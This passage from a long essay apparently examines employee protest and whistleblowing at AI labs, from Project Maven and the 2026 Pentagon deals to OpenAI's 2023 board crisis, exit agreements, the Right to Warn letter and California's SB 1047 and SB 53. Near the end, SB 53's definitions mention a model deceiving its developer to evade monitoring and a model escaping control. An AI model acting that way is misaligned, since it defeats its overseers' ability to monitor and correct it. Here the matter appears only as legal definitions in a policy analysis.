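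They had several advantages that Szilard had lacked. The bomb was no longer secret, so they could talk to newspapers and voters. They could also lobby hundreds of members of Congress, whereas Groves alone had been able to delay Szilard's petition until it was useless. The May-Johnson bill threatened their profession, which probably brought in physicists who had never worried much about Hiroshima. Garisto notes that most of the atomic scientists at first supported the bombings.

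They did not achieve their larger aim, international control. The United States proposed a scheme at the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Sixty years after the Franck Report, Vaynman (2005) wrote that the questions it raised about controlling nuclear material and restraining an arms race were still unresolved. Civilian control didn't slow the arms race either. The American stockpile grew to about 31,000 warheads by the late 1960s under the civilian commission that the 1946 law created.

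### Project Maven

Google's staff had a much easier task in 2018, because their own managers could give them what they wanted. Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage to help choose targets. In a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees said that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. *The New York Times* reported more than 3,100 signatures in April 2018, and the number later approached 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned.

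Google's parent company then had about 85,000 employees, so fewer than one in twenty signed, about the same share as signed the July 2026 statement at the three largest AI labs. A letter can evidently succeed without majority support. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It also published AI principles, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The pledge was narrower than the letter's request, and Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

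Google staff changed what their company did and perhaps delayed Maven, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025, six years and eight months after making it. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed people who thought staff had lost much of their influence in the meantime. One was Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven and shares the reporter's surname. She said layoffs had weakened staff across the industry, and that after 2018 Google had shut down its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists, which made organising harder.

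### Staff letters on military AI in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms. OpenAI's deal led to dissent among its staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The staff's dissent was at least a partial success, though customers may have worried Altman more than employees did.

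Google negotiated a similar deal for classified networks. On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Like Franck's committee, they based their duty on their work, writing that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they also objected that Google can't see what happens on a classified network that is cut off from the internet, so it would have to take the Pentagon's word that nobody was using its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

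Google signed anyway. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon named it on 1 May as one of eight companies with such agreements. Google's contract states its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers told Nolan this wording creates no enforceable obligation. One of them, Charlie Bullock, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful.

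The staff letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, from a workforce that had more than doubled since 2018. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the deal, because Google had never clearly announced it internally.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop the deal from inside the company. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he drafted a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts, asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for help over lunch, and contacted the chief executive directly when nobody else replied. He says senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, and nobody evaluated his framework. Dean had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, so a senior person can evidently oppose a policy in public and still not stop his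 own company from accepting it. This is only Turner's side of the story, and he acknowledges that the Pentagon might have rejected his framework even if Google had adopted it.

Several people left. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had resigned by June. In October Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, resigned from DeepMind because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for military work or for safely developing superintelligence later. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, followed him that month. She had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Google's contracts with the Israeli military had already troubled her, and she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday.

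Liguori told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, but that she didn't think stating facts was criticism. She said colleagues were afraid of retaliation and felt watched. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), which reports the BBC's interviews, also includes Google's reply that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Neither the letters nor the resignations had reversed the deal by late October.

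### Comparing the cases with frontier AI

Google's staff had the most success in 2018, when Google could grant their request by dropping Maven, one small contract, without affecting its main business. By 2026 the Pentagon had shown in its treatment of Anthropic that it would punish a refusal, and Google could point to several competitors that had already agreed. A request to slow frontier AI is even harder to grant, because it affects the main product of most of the companies involved. Szilard had to persuade only one president, but if an employee persuades her own managers, the other companies can still carry on.

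The Manhattan Project needed its Chicago scientists less in July 1945 than Google needed its engineers in 2018. The first bombs were nearly finished, so even a strike by every scientist in Chicago would probably not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. Google's engineers were expensive to replace, so the company had reason to take their threats to resign seriously, but the Pentagon could replace Google. Frontier companies will need researchers for the next model and the one after that, so a refusal to work could set them back more than it would have set back Groves that July. Researchers may not keep that advantage. The researcher who spoke to Nolan thought automation was already making it harder for staff to push back.

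The atomic scientists also faced a kind of secrecy that AI staff don't. Groves let each worker know only what the job required, and many didn't know they were making a bomb, so they couldn't have signed a petition about it. An AI researcher can discuss the general danger with anyone, and her employer may discuss it too. The closest match to this secrecy in AI is Google's classified work, where the company itself can't check how the customer uses its models.

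The gains written into law lasted longest. Presidents later handed most of the weapons to the armed forces, as the 1946 law allowed, but the atomic energy programme stayed under civilian control, and only a new law could have changed that. Google, by contrast, could delete its weapons pledge by editing a web page. But we can't learn much from either case about how to win an argument over whether a danger exists. Nobody on the Manhattan Project doubted that the bomb would kill people if it worked, and Google's staff objected to things a customer might do on purpose. Insiders who fear losing control of AI are predicting an accident that many of their colleagues don't expect, and they want governments to act before anything comparable to Hiroshima has happened.

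## OpenAI staff in 2023 and 2024: the board crisis, exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Staff who threaten to leave can have much more power at a frontier company than they had at Google. In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave unless the chief executive was reinstated, and he was back within five days of being fired.

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business at the time, and its directors had a duty to put the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity ahead of investors' profits. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he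 resigned from the company.

On Sunday Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring them over (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). On Monday staff released a letter threatening to take those jobs "imminently" unless the whole board resigned and reinstated the two men. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed (The Irish Times, 2023, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*), including Sutskever, who had apologised for his part in the dismissal. Altman then returned under a new board that retained D'Angelo but not Sutskever, McCauley or Toner.

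### Why almost everyone signed

Money was one obvious reason. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the offer would end in early December and was "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that, by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale either to fall through or to happen at a lower price. The sale went ahead after Altman's return.

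OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in 2025 that nothing supported the idea that staff had acted purely for money. A former employee who had signed called this a lie, saying that people had millions of dollars at stake and that colleagues kept asking how the dismissal would affect the sale. This is good evidence that money mattered, but not that it was the only motive.

The board had also given staff little reason to trust it. The signatories complained that the directors had provided no written evidence for their accusations, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. They also wrote that the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A director of a nonprofit with that mission could defend this view, but it must have alarmed staff whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

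The directors' reasons came out mostly in later testimony. According to Fortune's (2026) report on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley told the same court that the board had real doubts about whether it could believe Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra. Most employees knew little of this in November 2023, so those who might have sided with the board had almost no information to support doing so.

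Some people signed because they thought OpenAI would otherwise fall apart, which was the reason Sutskever gave. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had concerns about Altman's leadership but worked to bring him back. She said in June 2026 that the company would probably have disintegrated if she hadn't acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Toner, however, said Murati was waiting to see which side would win, without realising that she would decide it.

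Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had signed partly because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

Pressure from colleagues probably mattered too. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed Sutskever to change sides over the weekend, and Wccftech relays a Business Insider report that some employees felt pressure to sign. In the threshold model, the first few signatories take most of the risk, but here the risk moved to those who hadn't signed. Once the letter had 747 names, only 23 people were missing, and a returning chief executive could easily have identified them.

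Fear that OpenAI would collapse is a better explanation than loyalty to Altman for why 97% of staff signed. Many staff admired him, but loyalty can't explain the 97% because people who distrusted him signed too. Fear of collapse gave the loyal, the worried and those hoping to sell shares the same reason to sign.

### Staff power and opinions on safety

OpenAI's staff could make a strong threat to resign because Microsoft had jobs for all of them. Normally, people who consider resigning together must wonder whether the others will follow and where they will all work. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays reports that few staff wanted to join Microsoft, which they thought slow and bureaucratic. But the board couldn't safely assume that they were bluffing, since the company would be worth very little if it lost most of its researchers.

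The staff also had powerful allies. Investors were considering legal action against the board, and Nadella publicly supported Altman, so it is hard to tell how much of the outcome was due to the staff and how much to the investors. A mass threat to leave unless OpenAI slowed down would put staff and investors on opposite sides, and a rival seems unlikely to offer 700 people jobs that require them to work more slowly.

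The signatures are also very weak evidence of what staff thought about safety, because the board never asked them to choose between safety and speed. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, found that a breakdown in trust had caused it, as Fortune (2024) reports. The firm added that the decision had not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This may separate trust from safety too sharply. McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could properly oversee the company just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. Toner later said Altman had misinformed them about OpenAI's safety processes, but staff had not heard either argument when they signed.

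Platformer's Casey Newton interpreted the revolt as evidence that the vast majority preferred to work at a traditional startup whose success could make them rich. Many surely did, but Campbell also signed, and she wanted the opposite. Three former employees counted 394 people at OpenAI who signed the July 2026 statement on controlling the pace of AI, under 4% of its staff. Comparing that share with the 97% doesn't show how much staff care about Altman relative to safety, because someone could want both or neither.

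The episode weakened OpenAI's board, which had the formal power to make the company slow down. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. Any later board would also know that it might be unable to dismiss the chief executive if staff and investors objected.

### The departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. Both resigned less than a year later, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

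Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on 17 May 2024. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and they had reached a breaking point. His team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring, alignment and preparing for the effects of the next generations of models.

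Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer response the next day, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had repeatedly drawn attention to the risks of powerful AI and had laid the foundations for releasing it safely. They said there was no proven playbook, and that the company needed to test its products rigorously and follow closely how people used them. They didn't directly answer Leike's complaint about computing power, which was the easiest of his claims to check. Within days, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work of Leike's team, that the team had never received the fifth it was promised.

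Sutskever did not explain why he left, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. William Saunders, a researcher on the superalignment team, had resigned in February. He had joined in 2021 hoping that OpenAI would face hard questions about how much power people would keep once machines could do their jobs. He told TIME that the company was putting those questions off in favour of "the next new shiny product". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work better than people.

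The departures continued. In August Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety had left. Late in the year OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team, where Campbell studied how the company and the world should prepare for AGI. Its members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she couldn't find one that would let her do the work she wanted. She testified that it would be difficult for the company to achieve its mission without that work.

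Hirschman warned that the most concerned members leave first, and this fits OpenAI fairly well. But the company also kept other safety staff and hired new ones, and some of those who left took their research to rivals. Leike, for example, moved to Anthropic, so the field kept a safety researcher whom OpenAI lost.

### How the exit agreements worked

Few of the people who left OpenAI before May 2024 criticised it in public. Their exit papers gave them a strong reason not to.

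OpenAI paid staff partly in units, which resembled shares and entitled holders to part of the company's future profits. It asked departing employees to release it from legal claims. The termination letter told them to sign the release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, according to text that the blogger Hasnain quoted from the news site Vox. But in two cases Vox reviewed, the employee had only seven days to consider the agreement itself before the offer expired.

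The agreement included lifelong confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who obtained it, wrote in a summary reproduced by Willison (2024) that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised OpenAI, could lose all their vested units.

This threat was much harsher than the usual loss of unvested shares, because the employee had already earned the vested ones. Business Insider reports that a California employment lawyer called it "egregious and unusual".

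OpenAI said it never cancelled anyone's vested units, but the threat could still pressure people to sign. Suppose a researcher had $2 million in vested units (staff holdings worth millions were common) and thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she refused. Refusing would cost her $200,000 on average, and she would gain only the freedom to criticise her old employer. Most people would sign, including many who had criticisms to make.

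The secrecy added to the effect. Only someone who had refused to sign could safely reveal the arrangement. Leavers who had signed could not tell colleagues what to expect, so each person had to decide alone, against a deadline, whether to sign. New recruits couldn't ask for better terms because they didn't know about these. Outsiders who noticed that former staff rarely complained could easily have thought they had nothing to complain about. When a former employee praised the company, nobody could tell that she was forbidden to criticize it.

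### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's apology

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He believed he was giving up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and *The New York Times* later put the equity at about $1.7 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, but he had not promised to avoid criticizing the company. In online comments that spring he explained what he had turned down, which gave outsiders a first clear sign that OpenAI was asking departing staff to make that promise.

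The terms became public on 17 May 2024, the same day as Leike's posts, when Piper (2024) described the agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, an article about the safety team's collapse. Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so over a refusal to sign. He said the provision should never have been in the company's documents, and that he hadn't known about it but should have.

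Vox published more documents on 22 May. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a termination letter containing the threat. In April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation documents for the company that held staff equity, and these gave OpenAI broad powers to take back units or stop people from selling them. Gizmodo concluded that Altman did know about the provision. His signature on long legal papers doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it would make not knowing about it harder to excuse.

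Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a 2025 court declaration, writing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was. Fortune (2025) reports that Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor. Altman denies having known, and no court has ruled on the point.

In the week of the leak, OpenAI wrote to former employees, including those who had never signed an exit agreement, promising not to cancel their vested equity. It released those who had signed from their non-disparagement terms, unless those terms also bound the company, and removed such terms from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo kept the equity he had expected to lose.

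This was probably the clearest success for OpenAI's critics in these two years. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI dropped a provision that had lasted five years. As with Google and Maven, the company could grant the request on its own and give up little by doing so. The threat was also very hard to defend in public.

Saunders still worried about his equity after the apology. He had signed the agreement to keep his right to sell it. When he spoke to TIME in June, OpenAI had told him that it wouldn't enforce the terms, but he thought he might never get access to units worth millions. He had some reason to worry, because OpenAI controlled who could take part in its tender offers. CNBC reported that month that the company had let some former staff sell only $2 million in units when current staff could sell $10 million. OpenAI then said it would treat both groups alike.

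Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that OpenAI's promise didn't change the law that had let it propose these terms. Another company could use similar terms. Courts might well refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk being sued.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Piper's article, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

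| Company | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The named OpenAI signatories were Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, also signed, as did Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current employee of either company to give his name. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

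The signatories accepted that AI could bring enormous benefits, but listed risks ranging from worse inequality to human extinction. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that special forms of corporate governance can't overcome these incentives. OpenAI's nonprofit board, the best-known example of such a structure, had lost to the company's staff and investors in the November crisis six months earlier, though the signatories didn't mention it.

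The signatories also argued that staff knew things outsiders didn't, because companies had to tell governments little about the dangers of their models and the public nothing. Until governments could oversee the companies properly, staff were therefore among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stopped staff from taking their concerns to anyone except the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories didn't involve breaking the law.

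They asked companies for four commitments:

1. **No ban on criticism:** the company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. **An anonymous channel:** current and former staff could anonymously raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and could verify that the process protected their identity.
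3. **Open criticism:** staff could also raise such concerns with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. **No retaliation for disclosure as a last resort:** the company would not punish staff who publicly shared confidential information about risk after other routes had failed.

The fourth commitment is the most demanding. The signatories agreed that people should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should try the anonymous channel first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. A company would understandably worry about who decides whether the other routes have failed.

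The Right to Warn letter also asked companies for voluntary promises after arguing that their incentives make them unreliable, which is hard to reconcile. The best defence is that a promise not to punish critics is easier to check than a promise to be careful, because the critics can report a breach. The request was also modest in that it did not ask OpenAI or Google to train fewer models or release them later.

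### The responses

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It said it would keep talking to governments and others. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff, but did not adopt the four commitments. Google DeepMind made no public comment, according to TIME.

A week before the letter, OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee made up largely of board members, as VentureBeat notes. Altman was on the committee, and Saunders objected that Altman seemed to feel the need to sit on every group that might oversee him. Altman left the committee that September.

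Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, publicly criticised the signatories. He argued that safety work depends on colleagues trusting each other to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". The objection is serious because managers who expect leaks may stop telling safety researchers about the most worrying results. The signatories had partly anticipated it by accepting that staff should raise concerns through protected channels first. But if managers ignore a safety team that keeps every secret, the team cannot protect outsiders.

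Newton found the accusations thin and pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific charge in *The New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first, but later gave the claim some support by admitting that it had tested the product on users in India before getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

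Kokotajlo and Saunders told TIME that broad confidentiality agreements made it risky to speak even without non-disparagement terms. Kokotajlo added that the laws protecting whistleblowers elsewhere didn't apply to AI, an industry with few rules to break. This is a fair answer to Newton's complaint about missing evidence, but not to his complaint that people who sign such letters have "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would look like. They could propose a testing standard, for example, without using confidential documents. Newton preferred Aschenbrenner's long essay, which appeared the same day and made a detailed public argument without exposing company secrets. He still thought employees should be able to talk about the dangers they see.

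### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. The whistleblowers alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up their right to SEC whistleblower rewards.

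An SEC rule forbids anyone, including private companies, from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower rewards. So the complaint had a solid legal basis if the whistleblowers had described the agreements correctly. But it was narrower than the Right to Warn letter, because securities law protects people who report that a company has misled investors, and would give little help to someone who thinks a model is too dangerous even though the company has described it honestly.

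OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make disclosures covered by law, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC doesn't normally say whether it is investigating a complaint.

### Progress on the four commitments

OpenAI has gone furthest on the first, with the changes it made in May 2024. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements had included such terms, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. It added a similar promise to its safety policy that October. Not every company has made this change, judging by Liguori's account of the contract that forbids her from ever criticising Google.

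Companies have only partly met the second request. OpenAI has its hotline, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. California has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But reports made through an internal channel still go to the company, and the signatories had also asked for a way to reach an independent organisation with technical expertise.

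The third is hard to judge, because a company can welcome criticism for years and then punish someone in an ambiguous case. OpenAI was accused of this in October 2026, after it dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work".

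Forlini (2026) reports both sides in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, which he said was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, and that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. The company told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. It hasn't disclosed the details, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished criticism or a real breach of the rules.

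In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that staff had been able to disagree openly and consult outside experts, but that their former colleagues were now afraid to. They denied leaking a story about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's latest model. They also argued that if conduct that was normal one month could lead to dismissal the next, everyone else at the company would have to guess what was allowed. Even if OpenAI was right about all three of them, its vague explanation left staff having to guess.

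Neither OpenAI nor Google has publicly accepted the fourth commitment in the form the signatories wanted. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would not go that far either. Bullock and Arnold note that it would protect staff who tell the government or their company about a substantial and specific danger, but not those who tell journalists or watchdog groups. They think this limit is sensible, because a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand trade secrets to competitors. But the limit would leave an employee unprotected if she went public after trying every official route and finding that nobody acted.

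## California's AI safety bills: staff support and legal protection for staff

California's legislators were already considering an AI safety bill, SB 1047, when the Right to Warn letter appeared in June 2024. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had written the bill, and the Senate had passed it by 32 votes to 1. The letter's signatories had asked companies for voluntary promises, but two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill by quoting the letter's first lines.

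### What SB 1047 would have required

The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed that August covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It mainly addressed "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to stop their models causing or enabling such harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. They would also have had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut down every copy of the model they controlled, hire an outside auditor each year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

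The bill would also have stopped developers from punishing workers who told the state about a breach of the law or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Contractors counted as workers, and so did unpaid advisers who dealt with these risks.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI said it would slow innovation and that Congress should regulate AI instead. Anthropic asked for changes in July, got many of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported it. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers.

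Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, answered the company in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024). They wrote that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that a real law was available. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had suggested specific amendments.

### The staff letter of September 2024

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, a larger group of current and former staff asked him to sign it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and also mentioned xAI's head of legal. The group wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They said it was "feasible and appropriate"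 for companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. They accepted that regulating a new technology involves uncertainty, but thought the bill was a meaningful step forward.

Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the number of signatures at 113. It cited a *San Francisco Standard* count of 37 signatories who worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The others included former employees, people who withheld their names and Anthropic staff, such as co-founder Chris Olah.

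Unlike Olah, the 37 were asking for something their employers were trying to prevent, so their signatures are better evidence of conviction than his. But they were very few, and OpenAI's 15 signatories were only around 1% of its staff, which by then numbered well over a thousand.

### The case against the bill and Newsom's veto

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto on behalf of a coalition of business groups. It objected to "unrealistic guarantees", to liability "regardless of culpability" and to a rule that would have required large computing providers to check their customers' identities. The complaint about liability was overstated, at least by September, because a developer that took reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, would have complied with the bill's main rule. But nobody could predict with much confidence what a court would consider reasonable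 care for a kind of product that had never caused a disaster.

AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* came from researchers who had differing views about the risks but all wanted Newsom to sign. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of an image collection that helped start the modern AI boom, opposed the bill. She argued that it would punish a model's original developer for what other people did with the model, and that the shutdown rule would scare programmers away from building on openly published models. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, called the requirements technically infeasible and said they would reduce access to the most advanced work.

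The final text partly met the objection about shutdowns, because its shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled. Li's point about misuse was harder to answer. A company that publishes a model can't stop strangers from removing its safeguards, so a duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm from modified versions might have led it not to publish. Whether that would have been good or bad depends on how dangerous one thinks such models are.

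Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to act, but wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and said that regulation should follow evidence about how AI was developing.

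His first reason can't explain much, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models. The more important difference is probably that SB 53 requires much less of companies. It has no general duty to prevent critical harm, no shutdown rule and no compulsory audit.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise him on frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces SB 53 to that group's report, which proposed letting companies design their own precautions while the state checked the companies' claims about them. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

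Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 with little in it except whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing centre. He added the rules on safety plans and incidents that summer. Starting with whistleblowers was good politics, because the protections place no burden on a company unless it wants to retaliate. Bullock and Arnold noted that they drew favourable reactions even from libertarian-minded commentators such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

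OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by August 2026 it wanted California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

### How SB 53 protects whistleblowers

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to "covered employees", who, according to the text on FindLaw, are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include model theft that leads to damage, loss of control that injures someone, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

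LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53's definition of protected staff could cover only a few members of the safety team, or a large share of a company's staff, since anyone in information security helps to prevent theft. A court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also found the protections too weak as written, but thought the state could compensate by interpreting them generously.

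The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company has broken SB 53. The second is that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to be right, but the danger must reach SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), and a model must cause it in one of these ways:

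- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a human criminal directs doesn't count under the second of these, however large it is.

A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The list does not include journalists, outside safety organisations or the public.

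Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law's main whistleblower section, also on FindLaw, requires the company to update the person who made the report each month on the investigation and the actions it has taken. Directors and officers must see the reports and responses every quarter, but the company need not show a report to a director or officer accused in it. This makes it harder for managers to keep a serious complaint from the board.

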